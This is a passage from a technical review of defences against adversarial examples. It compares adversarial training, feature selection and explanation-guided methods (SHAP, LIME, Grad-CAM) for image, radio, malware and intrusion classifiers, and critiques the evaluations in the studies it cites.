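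Saadouni and colleagues do make such a comparison. They converted network traffic into images, extracted features with VGG16, an existing image network, and classified the features with a random forest. For cleaning, they used a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They trained it only on clean images, in the hope that the reconstruction would leave out adversarial noise. For adversarial training, they retrained the random forest on clean and attacked images and left VGG16 unchanged. The accuracies were:

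| Defence | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00% | 47.00% | 17.55% | 50.69% |
| Adversarial training | 97.46% | 96.84% | 97.38% | 97.01% |
| Autoencoder | 98.35% | 99.48% | 48.69% | 99.54% |
| Both | 99.45% | 99.61% | 99.56% | 99.62% |

At ε = 0.1, the autoencoder does slightly better than adversarial training. At ε = 0.3, it fails under FGSM, while adversarial training still works. Combining the two defenses gives the highest accuracy in every column. The autoencoder's success against PGD at ε = 0.3 is less impressive than it looks, because that attack did no more damage to the undefended system than PGD at ε = 0.1. The attack may have moved the inputs too little in total to use the larger budget.

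The attacks used only VGG16's gradients and did not account for either defence, so the results show only how well the system handles an attacker who does not know about the defences. The autoencoder and VGG16 both have usable gradients, so a white-box attacker could compute the gradient through both together and look for perturbations that survive the cleaning. PixelDefend, which also cleans images, lost most of its robustness when Athalye and colleagues adapted their attack to it. Testing a similarly adapted attack on the autoencoder, with and without adversarial training, would show whether cleaning adds any protection.

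## Selecting features without adversarial training

Some defences change a model's input instead of its training. They drop columns from a table, blank out parts of an image or delete points from a signal, often guided by an explanation method. Several studies combine this with adversarial training. Judging the combination requires knowing how well feature selection works by itself.

### Two arguments about fewer features

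Dropping features gives an attacker less to change, but it doesn't always make a model safer. In a linear model, FGSM shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so each dropped feature removes a term from that sum. But the model also loses what the feature contributed to the right answer, and retraining usually puts more weight on the features that remain, which increases their terms in the sum.

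Which effect is larger depends on the features. Suppose feature A is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and feature B is +0.2 and −0.2 in the same classes. Either feature alone classifies every clean input correctly, so selecting features by accuracy alone would not favour A. The three models below all have 100% clean accuracy and give every clean input a score of 1.2 in favour of its class. The perturbation budget ε is 0.3.

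| Features kept | Weights | FGSM score shift | Shift as a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 50% |
| A only | 1.2 | 0.36 | 30% |
| B only | 6 | 1.8 | 150% |

Dropping B makes the model safer, while dropping A lets FGSM flip every input. The share in the last column equals ε divided by the average feature size, where each feature counts in proportion to its absolute weight. The formula does not include the number of features. Selection helps against FGSM when it keeps features that differ widely between the classes and hurts when it keeps features that differ only slightly.

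The number of features does matter against an attacker who changes a few of them a lot. For example, a spam filter might use ten words, each worth +1 in spam and −1 in legitimate mail, with a weight of 0.1 on each. Another might use only one of those words, with a weight of 1. Both give a spam email a score of 1, and FGSM with ε = 0.3 shifts both scores by 0.3. But a spammer who disguises words, changing each from +1 to −1, has to disguise six to get past the first filter and only one to get past the second.

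### Predictive features that small changes can reverse

Image classifiers seem to rely on many features like B. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. In the example above, an attack with ε = 0.3 lowers A's unscaled average from 1 to 0.7 and B's from 0.2 to −0.1, so B is useful but non-robust.

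To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images slightly so that an ordinary network assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, every label in the new training set looked wrong. In this version of the experiment, all images from the same original class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on their visible content would have learned the wrong answers. A new network trained on this set still classified 43.7% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned to do so from patterns that people don't notice.

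They also tried to remove these patterns. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. The new images should therefore contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The attacks below limit the Euclidean length of the change, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1:

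| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Removing features therefore made ordinary training much more robust, and the result seems reliable. In a version that started from random noise, accuracy against perturbations of length 0.25 stayed at about 48% or higher under PGD with up to 2,500 steps. But adversarial training gave far more robustness and higher clean accuracy. The filtering also needed an adversarially trained network to identify the features, so it doesn't avoid adversarial training.

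These features are patterns spread over many pixels, so deleting some pixels may not remove them. Removing all of them might not be enough either, because Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one model's particular weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

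### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Research on spam filters had already found that ordinary feature selection can make evasion easier. A filter with a smaller dictionary may be just as accurate on normal email, but a spammer may need to change fewer words to get past it. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, a paper first published in 2015, proposed choosing the features that maximise

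G + λS

where G is the classifier's accuracy, S is the average number of changes an attacker needs to evade it, and λ sets the balance. Their method adds or removes one feature at a time. At each step it trains a classifier for every candidate set, attacks it and keeps the best set.

The experiment used a linear spam filter with 500 candidate words. The attacker could change up to 20 words, and either knew the filter exactly or attacked a substitute trained on 500 emails. When 100, 200, 300 or 400 words were kept, filters built with adversary-aware selection detected significantly more attacked spam than those built with ordinary selection, and were about as accurate on unaltered email. But an attacker who had only the substitute and knew which words the filter used could still get spam through almost every time by changing 20 words.

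A second test used a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, with 114 keywords as features. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removal could corrupt the file. Adversary-aware selection again did better on average, but against a fully informed attacker few of the differences were statistically significant. The method mostly kept keywords that are more frequent in malicious files, since the attacker could not remove these but could add keywords typical of harmless files.

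Zhang and colleagues also checked whether evenly spread weights make a linear classifier harder to evade, as earlier work had assumed. Across 200 classifiers, the correlation between evenness and resistance to evasion was almost zero. They suggest that the evenness measure fails because it ignores the data. The example with features A and B supports this, since the same weight is much riskier on B than on A.

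### What the Lasso study measured

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, set out to disprove the claim that feature selection weakens security. They selected features with Lasso, which pushes many weights to zero by adding a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. For each model, they searched for the smallest successful white-box attack under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They divided the ℓ1 distance by the number of features and the ℓ2 distance by the square root of that number. The ℓ∞ distance needs no adjustment.

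For a classifier that separates handwritten 7s from 9s, cutting the features from 784 to 10 multiplied the adjusted distance by 4 for ℓ1, 7 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞. Accuracy fell by about 4.5%. With 100 features, the average of the three distances doubled and accuracy fell by about 1.5%. Adjusted distances also rose for ransomware and PDF malware.

Two of the paper's statements need correcting. One sentence describes the ℓ∞ distance as falling when features are removed, which contradicts the tenfold rise. The ℓ1 figures also conflict, because the unadjusted distance was three times as large for the full model as for the smallest, which had 78 times fewer features. The adjusted distance should therefore rise about 26-fold, not fourfold.

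Bao and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues mostly about what to measure. A spammer cares how many words to change, not what share of the filter's dictionary they make up, so the unadjusted ℓ1 distance is the relevant one. That distance fell in Bao and colleagues' experiment too. Bao and colleagues defend the adjustment by showing that attacks on small models differ more from clean data statistically, which should make the attacks easier to detect, but this helps only if the system has a detector.

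The ℓ∞ result is the most relevant to FGSM and PGD, and it favours selection without any adjustment. However, Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, the same sum that determines the FGSM shift in a linear model. Lasso therefore favours features like A, which give a large score for little weight. The gain may come more from the penalty than from the smaller number of features. Retraining on the same ten pixels without the penalty would separate the two effects.

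### Mixed results from other methods

Comparisons across selection methods don't show a general benefit. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, applied four methods to five types of malware classifier. All four reduced the accuracy that the support vector machine lost to attacks. But principal component analysis, which replaces the features with a few combinations of them, made the nearest-neighbour classifier lose much more accuracy when the attacker altered test inputs.

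That attack added one constant to every feature of every test input, which is much cruder than FGSM. The study's score also measures only how much feature selection changes the accuracy lost to the attack. If selection lowered a model's clean accuracy from 90% to 70% and its attacked accuracy from 60% to 50%, the score would still be positive, because the loss would shrink from 30 points to 20.

Rajhans and Khawarey report that robustness falls as the number of features rises, but other differences between the datasets they compare could explain the result. Their numbers also don't clearly support this trend. In their follow-up, they describe the network-traffic data as having the larger feature space, yet its robustness index is higher than that of the phishing data under FGSM and slightly higher under PGD.

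Discarding fine detail from images gives only partial protection. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) tested classifiers that use hand-designed summaries of the edges in an image. Averaging over larger blocks raised a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy under FGSM from 0.30 to 0.60. But even the best setting lost 17–31% of its accuracy on adversarial examples generated using a neural network, and an attack designed for these classifiers could reduce it further.

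### What SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM measure

Explanation methods offer another way to choose features. They give each feature an attribution score for its part in a prediction.

- SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It averages how much the output changes when a feature joins the others, over all possible combinations of those others. For a linear model with independent features, this is the weight times the feature's distance from its average. With weights (2, −1, 0.5), input (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) and averages of zero, the SHAP values are 0.6, −0.4 and 0.1, which add up to the score of 0.3.
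- LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them, usually a linear one. The simple model's weights are the scores.
- Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for an image network. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds them up and sets negative values to zero.

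A high attribution score means that a feature or region pushed this prediction towards the class, but it does not measure how easily an attacker could reverse that effect. Suppose a model gives feature A a weight of 1 and feature B a weight of 5, and each adds 1 to the model's output, so both have the same SHAP value. FGSM with ε = 0.3 shifts A's contribution by 0.3 and B's by 1.5. Selecting the features with the highest attribution scores can therefore keep the most fragile ones.

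*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for features with discrete values. It proves that a feature appears in some minimal adversarial example exactly when it is logically relevant to the prediction, and argues that Shapley rankings are unrelated to this relevance. Many applied studies don't test the difference between the two. For instance, in *XAI-based Feature Selection for Improved Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Arreche, Guntur and Abdallah (2024) use SHAP rankings to choose features and compare the results by accuracy and similar metrics on held-out traffic, which don't measure performance on altered inputs.

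Attacks can also change the scores. Rajhans and Khawarey found that attacks disturbed SHAP values and predictions together, so a mask computed from an attacked input may differ from the one computed from the original. Someone who controls the model can manipulate the scores more directly. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) built biased classifiers designed to hide their use of a sensitive feature. In one version, SHAP no longer ranked the feature first for 84% to 100% of inputs, depending on the dataset.

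### Masking images with Grad-CAM

In 2025, Wang, Uddin and colleagues, in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, used Grad-CAM to mask images and retrained a small network on the results, without adversarial training. They tried three masks. One blacked out regions with low scores in a larger network's heatmap, and another blurred them. The third suppressed regions that the small network used but the larger one did not. On CIFAR-10, the blurred and difference masks gave these accuracies:

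| Mask | Attack | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 28.26% | 30.37% |
| Difference | FGSM, ε = 0.10 | 9.56% | 10.66% |
| Difference | PGD, ε = 0.01 | 8.91% | 8.26% |
| Difference | PGD, ε = 0.10 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Blurred | PGD, ε = 0.01 | 8.97% | 10.06% |
| Blurred | PGD, ε = 0.10 | 0.00% | 9.89% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. Wang and colleagues regard the increase from 0% to 9.89% as a significant improvement, but it only brings accuracy to about chance level. Accuracy with the blurred mask stayed near 10% at all ten budgets, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it stayed near 1%. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the mask lowered accuracy at ε = 0.01 from 12.66% to 8.83%. The only gain clearly above chance in the table is two percentage points under the weakest FGSM attack. By comparison,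 PGD-trained networks keep about 45% accuracy or more at a budget of about 0.03.

Wang and colleagues do not describe an attack that accounts for the masking. An attacker who knew about the masking could also target the larger network's heatmap to influence which parts of the image the defence removes. The results are weak even without such an attack.

### Deleting radio signal samples with SHAP

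SHAP-based deletion has produced larger gains in radio classification, where a network identifies which of 11 modulation schemes a signal uses. In *Information Importance-Aware Defense against Adversarial Attack for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) attacked 330 labelled signals, each 128 points long, with FGSM. They computed each point's SHAP value for the correct class and added up the values across signals. Among misclassified signals, 60 to 78 points had negative totals, depending on the attack's strength. They deleted these points from unattacked training signals, fine-tuned the network on what remained, and deleted the same points from new attacked signals before classifying them.

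This improved classification by 15–20% over the original network and did better than FGSM adversarial training at all four attack strengths. But the attacker apparently did not know about the deletion. The attacked signals still had all 128 points, so the gradients used to attack them must have come from a different network than the shortened one that classified them. An informed attacker would compute the shortened network's gradient and change only the points it keeps. The defender also had labelled examples of the attack and chose which points to delete separately for each strength.

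Fine-tuning without deletion did about as well against the weaker attacks, so deletion seems to have helped mainly against the stronger ones. Deleting the same number of points at random would show whether the SHAP values matter or whether any change to the input disrupts an attack designed for the full signal.

*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that deletes only the points with the most negative values, because a point that misleads the network about one modulation scheme may help with another. It also covers BIM, PGD and the C&W attack. The attacker again alters the full signal before the deletion, and the defender again needs labelled signals altered by the same attack. This version also fine-tunes the network on adversarial examples, so its overall gains do not measure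 the effect of deletion alone.

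## Combining explanation-based feature selection with adversarial training

When a defence combines feature selection with adversarial training, either part could account for a gain over an undefended model. Measuring the effect of each requires comparing four versions of the model: one with no defence, one with feature selection alone, one with adversarial training alone, and one with both.

Suppose a model's accuracy under PGD is 0% with neither method, 8% with feature selection alone, 45% with adversarial training alone and 46% with both. Testing only the first and last versions would show a 46-point gain, but not that feature selection added just one point to adversarial training. Someone who already uses adversarial training needs to know the difference between the last two.

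For a fair comparison, all four versions should use the same network and data, and the two adversarially trained ones should use the same training attack, perturbation budget and number of epochs. A fifth version with the same number of features removed at random would show whether the explanations matter. Testers should attack every version with FGSM, PGD and an adaptive attack, but BIM adds little to a test that already includes PGD.

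The right adaptive attack depends on when the defence uses its explanations. If the defence uses them only during training, or to drop a fixed set of columns from tabular data, a strong white-box attack on the finished model is already adaptive. If the defence computes a new explanation for every input and acts on it, the attack must also target the explanation.

### Three studies scored against this comparison

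Three studies train image networks with both explanation-based feature selection and adversarial training. In *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024) replace unimportant pixels with random values during training. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) push the network's heatmaps towards chosen regions of the image. In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) mask pixels that LIME helps to identify as harmful.

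| Study | No defence | Explanations alone | Adversarial training alone | Both | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesmi and colleagues | yes | yes | yes, with FGSM | yes | FGSM, PGD, BIM with momentum |
| Chen and colleagues | yes | yes | nearly | yes | PGD |
| Wang and colleagues | one "baseline" | no | no | yes | FGSM, PGD |

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to run all four versions with features removed. Chen and colleagues come closest, but their method changes which features the network relies on without removing any from the input. All three studies seem to use explanations only during training, so a standard test such as AutoAttack would have provided much of the evidence needed to judge robustness, but none of them reports one.

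### Masking unimportant pixels

Guesmi and colleagues attack each training image, compute the gradient of the network's output for every pixel of the attacked image, and replace the pixels with the smallest gradients by random values. The training loss has three terms: the cross-entropy on the clean image, the cross-entropy on the attacked image, and a penalty when the output for the masked attacked image differs from the output for the clean one. The version without adversarial training masks clean images instead. These are the MNIST accuracies under PGD at ε = 0.2, averaged over five runs:

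| Training | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.36% |
| Masking alone | 49.08% |
| Adversarial training alone (FGSM) | 8.33% |
| Both, masking before the attack | 48.95% |
| Both, masking after the attack | 55.69% |

The combination beats adversarial training alone by 47 points, but only because adversarial training alone did worse than no defence, as plain FGSM training often does under PGD. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept about 89% accuracy on MNIST under AutoAttack at a larger ε of 0.3. The networks differ, but the combination's 55.69% at ε = 0.2 is so much lower that the combination probably protects less well than ordinary PGD training.

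The two versions with adversarial training may also have been trained on different attacks. Guesmi and colleagues specify FGSM for one version, but for the combined version they say only that the algorithm uses the worst perturbation within the allowed bounds, not which attack generates it.

Masking alone gained 33 points without adversarial examples in training, which would be remarkable if it held up. The penalty trains the network to ignore pixels whose gradients are already small. This could flatten the loss around each image, or it could make the gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Guesmi and colleagues report neither the number of PGD steps nor a black-box attack, so the result fits either explanation.

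### Steering the network's heatmaps

Chen and colleagues keep every pixel and add explanation terms to the loss. One term penalises changes in the Grad-CAM heatmap when PGD alters the image. Another penalises differences between the heatmap and a reference map of the regions that should matter. They trained ResNet-50 networks on two photo datasets, one of common objects and one of wild animals, and tested them with ten-step PGD at ε = 0.02.

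Chen and colleagues mainly compare their method with other published methods, and the gains look very large. On animal photographs from one camera location, their method reached 42.40% accuracy under PGD, while none of the others reached 10%. When they removed the reference-map term, accuracy under attack was 42.82%, so adversarial training accounts for nearly the whole gain at that location. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, the reference map raised accuracy under attack from 97.34% to 98.23%.

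In the version described as adversarial training alone, Chen and colleagues set the reference map's weight to zero, but by their formula the adversarial loss still penalizes changes in the heatmap. The small differences therefore measure only the effect of the reference map, and the effect of the heatmap penalty remains unknown.

The reference map improved the explanations. On Caltech101, blanking out the region highlighted by the heatmap lowered the network's confidence in the true class by 9.65 points with the map and 3.40 points without it, so the network trained with the map relied more on the highlighted region. Chen and colleagues call adversarial training alone a reasonable choice for users who don't need explanations.

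### How the LIME-guided method works

Wang and colleagues start from a network with ordinary training and improve it in rounds. Each round goes as follows.

1. LIME scores every feature of an input.
2. The method flags a feature if it meets any of three conditions. A feature is irrelevant if its LIME score is high but a reference network, a ResNet-50, does not find it important. It is sensitive if the network's output has a steep gradient there. It is unstable if its LIME score varies a lot between slightly altered copies of the input.
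3. The method sets the flagged features to zero in the training images.
4. It adds a penalty to the loss equal to the average squared gradient over the flagged features.
5. It adds the loss on FGSM examples and retrains the network.

The rounds stop when robustness or the explanations settle. The full training loss is

L = L_task + α · L_adv + λ · L_reg

where L_task is the cross-entropy on the training images, L_adv is the same loss on FGSM examples, L_reg is the gradient penalty, and α and λ set the balance.

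The printed formula for flagging features differs from the written description. According to the description, a high LIME score counts against a feature only if the reference network disagrees. The formula flags any feature with a high score, so the method would mask the features that contribute most to the prediction. The code may follow the description, but readers who implement the formula would get a different defence.

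Wang and colleagues describe the reference network as well trained and more interpretable, but do not mention adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks rely heavily on patterns that small perturbations can reverse. If the reference ResNet-50 had only ordinary training, agreement with it could therefore keep fragile features from being masked.

### The CIFAR results

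Wang and colleagues compared their refined ResNet-18 with one control, which they call the baseline:

| Test images | Attack | ε | Baseline | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.01 | 54.29% | 72.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 0.01 | 30.41% | 43.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 0.03 | 11.38% | 24.62% |
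| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.01 | 23.06% | 41.96% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, average | FGSM | 0.03 | 22.21% | 82.45% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, average | PGD | 0.03 | 1.79% | 60.44% |

The gains are large, and much larger than those from the Grad-CAM masks that Wang and colleagues tried in 2025 without adversarial training. The obvious explanation is that the model was trained on FGSM examples. The study does not include a model trained on those examples alone, so it gives no evidence that LIME contributed anything. Its conclusion mentions ablation studies, which would remove one part of the method at a time, but the study reports no results from them.

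Results from other networks suggest that adversarial training alone could have produced the refined network's accuracy under attack. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8/255, a slightly larger budget than the 0.03 at which the refined network had 50.05%. Their network was also larger, so the comparison is rough.

The PGD attack may have been weak too. The baseline still scored 44.06% at ε = 0.01, whereas the undefended network in the group's Grad-CAM study scored about 9% at the same stated budget. The networks differ, but the gap is wide. It could be explained by too few attack steps or by applying ε after rescaling the pixels. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of steps or the step size.

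The dataset's makers created the corrupted images by adding noise, blur or simulated weather. Under FGSM at ε = 0.03, the refined network correctly classified 82.45% of these images but only 50.05% of the uncorrupted ones. Corruption should make images harder to classify, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. Training on corrupted images is one possible difference.

On foggy images, the refined network's accuracy under FGSM barely changed when the perturbation budget tripled, from 57.69% at ε = 0.01 to 57.48% at ε = 0.03, but its accuracy under PGD fell from 34.31% to 2.01%. This pattern is a clear warning sign of catastrophic overfitting. The refined network held up better on the other kinds of corruption, with 53% to 72% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03.

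### The claimed lower bound

Wang and colleagues also present a theorem that links explanations to robustness. It says that no perturbation smaller than a certain size can change the prediction:

smallest successful change ≥ min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / L_eff

Here f_y is the network's score for the true class and f_j its score for another class. L_eff is the size of the gradient of f_y with the entries for all flagged features set to zero. For an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget, that size is the sum of the absolute values of the remaining entries. Flagging more features makes L_eff smaller and the promised protection larger.

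The theorem assumes that the gradients for flagged features are small, but the formula treats them as zero. For example, suppose a linear model has weights (2, −1, 0.5), an input scores 0.3 for class A, and class B always scores zero. The smallest change that can flip the prediction is 0.3/3.5, or about 0.086 per feature. If the method flags the third feature, L_eff falls from 3.5 to 3, and the formula gives a safe limit of 0.1. However, an attack with ε = 0.09 can shift the score by 0.315, which is enough to change the prediction.

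With images, many small gradients can add up to a large error. If 2,000 flagged pixels each have a gradient of 0.001, they contribute 2 to the sum. If the unflagged pixels also contribute 2, the formula overstates the protection by a factor of two, even for a perfectly linear network. The denominator of a corrected formula would also include the number of flagged features times the largest gradient allowed for them.

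The final formula contains another mistake, unrelated to flagging. An attacker can lower the true class's score and raise another's at the same time, so the denominator needs the gradient of f_y − f_j. Wang and colleagues use that gradient in their derivation but replace it with the gradient of f_y alone in the result. Suppose we halve the linear model's score for class A, to 0.15, and make class B's score the negative of that, −0.15. The gap is still 0.3 and the predictions don't change. But the gradient of class A's score is half as large, so with no features flagged the formula gives 0.3/1.75, or about 0.171, twice the true value.

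Finally, the derivation uses a first-order approximation, which assumes that the gradient stays the same near the original image. Suppose the gap between the two scores is 0.04 − d² for a perturbation d. The slope at d = 0 is zero, so the formula implies that no perturbation can close the gap, but a perturbation of 0.2 does. A valid bound would use the largest gradient in the region the attacker can reach. Because a network with masked gradients would get an excellent score from this formula, the theorem does not guarantee robustness and cannot make up for the missing control.

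### Intrusion and malware detection

Security research also combines explanations with adversarial training, though often for a different purpose. Malik Al-Essa, Andresini, Appice and Malerba published a series of studies on this between 2022 and 2024. One of them, *An XAI-based adversarial training approach for cyber-threat detection* (2022), trains a neural network on FGSM examples and uses SHAP to explain its decisions on them. It then fine-tunes the network using the SHAP values as new features, which describe how each original feature affected the classification. This gives the network information about the features' effects without removing the fragile features.

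*PANACEA* (Andresini, Appice and Malerba, 2024), a later system from the same group, trains many networks with adversarial training and keeps a smaller set that vote together. It selects models rather than features, using an explanation method to measure which features each network depends on and favouring networks that depend on different ones. A varied set should recognise more kinds of attack traffic, because one network may detect a signature that another misses.

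Both studies report better accuracy at sorting network traffic into several classes, the first on two datasets and the second on four, one of which contains malware. These gains are in clean accuracy, which is measured on unperturbed inputs. The "attacks" that the models learn to recognise are intrusions and malicious programs, and the FGSM examples serve as extra training data that reduces overfitting. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when data are scarce, and rare types of intrusion have few examples. The results support using the method to train better detectors, but they don't establish robustness to FGSM or PGD, because a model could gain clean accuracy and still fail against an attacker who computes its gradients.

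Other researchers account for attacks more directly when choosing features. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) combines each feature's importance with a measure of how much accuracy changes when small random noise alters that feature. This addresses a weakness of SHAP rankings, which can put a fragile feature at the top. But testing features one at a time misses attacks that change many at once. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem with 10,000 weak features, noise in any one of them would leave accuracy unchanged, so each would look robust, yet an attacker who shifts them all can reverse nearly every prediction.

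Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, use adversarial examples to decide how to combine features. For instance, if an attacker replaces the Windows command CreateFile with the equivalent CreateFileEx, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same. Their system learns such combinations from pairs of original and altered programs, then feeds them to a classifier whose maliciousness score never falls when its inputs increase. They prove that if the training pairs cover every kind of change the attacker can make, no such change can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "harmless" one. The system uses no explanation method, but it shows feature design and adversarial examples supporting each other more clearly than any of the studies that use SHAP or LIME.

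### Using explanations to detect attacks

A defender can also use explanations to spot altered inputs, rather than to change what a model learns. *Explaining to defend* (Straus, Andreev and colleagues, 2026; published online in November 2025) applies this approach to loans between private individuals. It uses two neural networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. A detector based on SHAP values sends inputs that look altered to the adversarially trained network and the rest to the ordinary one.

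Compared with adversarial training alone, the switch raised the ROC AUC on clean data by 0.0541 and gave the same robustness under attack. That is a real advantage if it lasts, because it recovers accuracy lost through adversarial training. A false alarm also does little harm, since a competent model still handles the input.

The possible gain depends on how much adversarial training lowers clean performance. In the credit-scoring grid of Niewzwaag and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the clean AUC by at most 0.006, so even a perfect switch would have gained almost nothing.

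The pair's robustness depends on the detector. Suppose the adversarially trained network keeps 70% accuracy under attack and the ordinary one keeps none. If the detector catches every altered input, the pair also keeps 70%. If it catches 17%, as one detector did after Tramèr and colleagues adapted their attack to it, the pair keeps about 12%. Straus and colleagues report that their pair was as robust as the adversarially trained network alone, which implies that their detector missed very little in their tests. The switch's robustness depends most on whether it withstands a different test, in which an attacker tries to fool the detector and the ordinary network together.

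Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, built a similar detector for traffic from internet-connected devices such as sensors and household appliances. They call the list of SHAP values for a record its fingerprint. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the fingerprints of unaltered traffic. When it reconstructs a new fingerprint badly, with an error above 0.02, the system reports an attack. They compared this with a detector that they describe as adversarially trained on FGSM examples, using 10,000 clean and 10,000 altered records for each attack:

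| Records | Errors of the SHAP detector | Errors of the adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, reported as altered | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM, missed | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD, missed | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool, missed | 96 | 3,351 |

These figures measure how well each system separates altered records from clean ones. Adversarial training is normally meant to help a model classify altered records correctly, so the table does not compare SHAP with the usual defence. The control is also hard to interpret, because Sharma and colleagues write in one place that they trained it on FGSM examples and in another that they trained both detectors only on clean data.

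The count of false alarms may be misleading as well. The paper's formula computes the fingerprints only from malicious traffic. If the 10,000 clean test records were also malicious, the 45 false alarms don't show how the detector would handle harmless traffic, which makes up most of what a working system processes. Harmless records should have quite different SHAP values, because the classifier puts them in the opposite class, so the detector might report many of them as attacks.

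Their analysis of the fingerprints contains an error that makes it less reliable. They list the average SHAP value of 39 features under each attack, and the FGSM and DeepFool columns are identical. The two attacks work very differently, and the detector missed different numbers of examples from each, so one column is probably a copy of the other. The PGD column still shows large shifts, such as the time between packets moving from 33rd to fourth in importance.

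### Attacks on the explanation itself

All of these detectors assume that an attack which changes the prediction also leaves a visible mark on the explanation. The main objection to them is that an attacker can optimise for both. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, tested this with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They used PGD with a loss of two parts, one for the prediction and one for the heatmap:

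L = (1 − γ) · L_pred + γ · L_expl

where γ sets how much the heatmap counts. By changing L_expl, the attacker can keep the heatmap as it was, change it as much as possible, or make it match a chosen picture.

Against undefended networks, the attack that preserved the heatmap reduced accuracy to zero. The average squared difference between the heatmaps before and after was only 0.001, so a detector that looks for unusual Grad-CAM heatmaps would have had almost nothing to find. A version designed to change the heatmap as much as possible produced a difference of 0.339. Another version changed the prediction and also made the heatmap show a square, and it succeeded on 99.3% of images.

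When Hahnemann and colleagues maximised the cross-entropy for the true class, the prediction term outweighed the heatmap term, and 62.8% of images survived the heatmap-preserving attack. When they instead targeted the most likely wrong class, no images survived. A defender who tried only the first version could easily conclude that attacks on explanations are difficult.

SHAP gives the defender somewhat more protection than Grad-CAM, because a record's SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output for that record and its average output. If the output changes, at least some of the values must change, but the change can be small. Suppose an attacker lowers the probability that a record is malicious from 0.90 to 0.49, just enough to change the verdict, and spreads the fall of 0.41 evenly over the 39 features that Sharma and colleagues use. Each SHAP value then moves by about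 0.01, and the squared changes add up to about 0.004. If the autoencoder reconstructs the rest of the fingerprint well, the reconstruction error should stay far below the threshold of 0.02. Whether an attacker can produce such an even change in real traffic is unknown. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool are not designed to do so, because they target only the classifier, and Sharma and colleagues report no attack designed to spread the change this way.

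One response is to use an explanation method that is harder to fool. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests a new method against models built to hide their use of race or gender from SHAP and LIME, and presents it as invulnerable to that trick. But in those tests the deceiver builds the model and designs it around the particular altered inputs that SHAP or LIME will generate. This is a different problem from an attack in which someone sends altered inputs to a model that was not built to deceive.

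### Explanation-aware adversarial training

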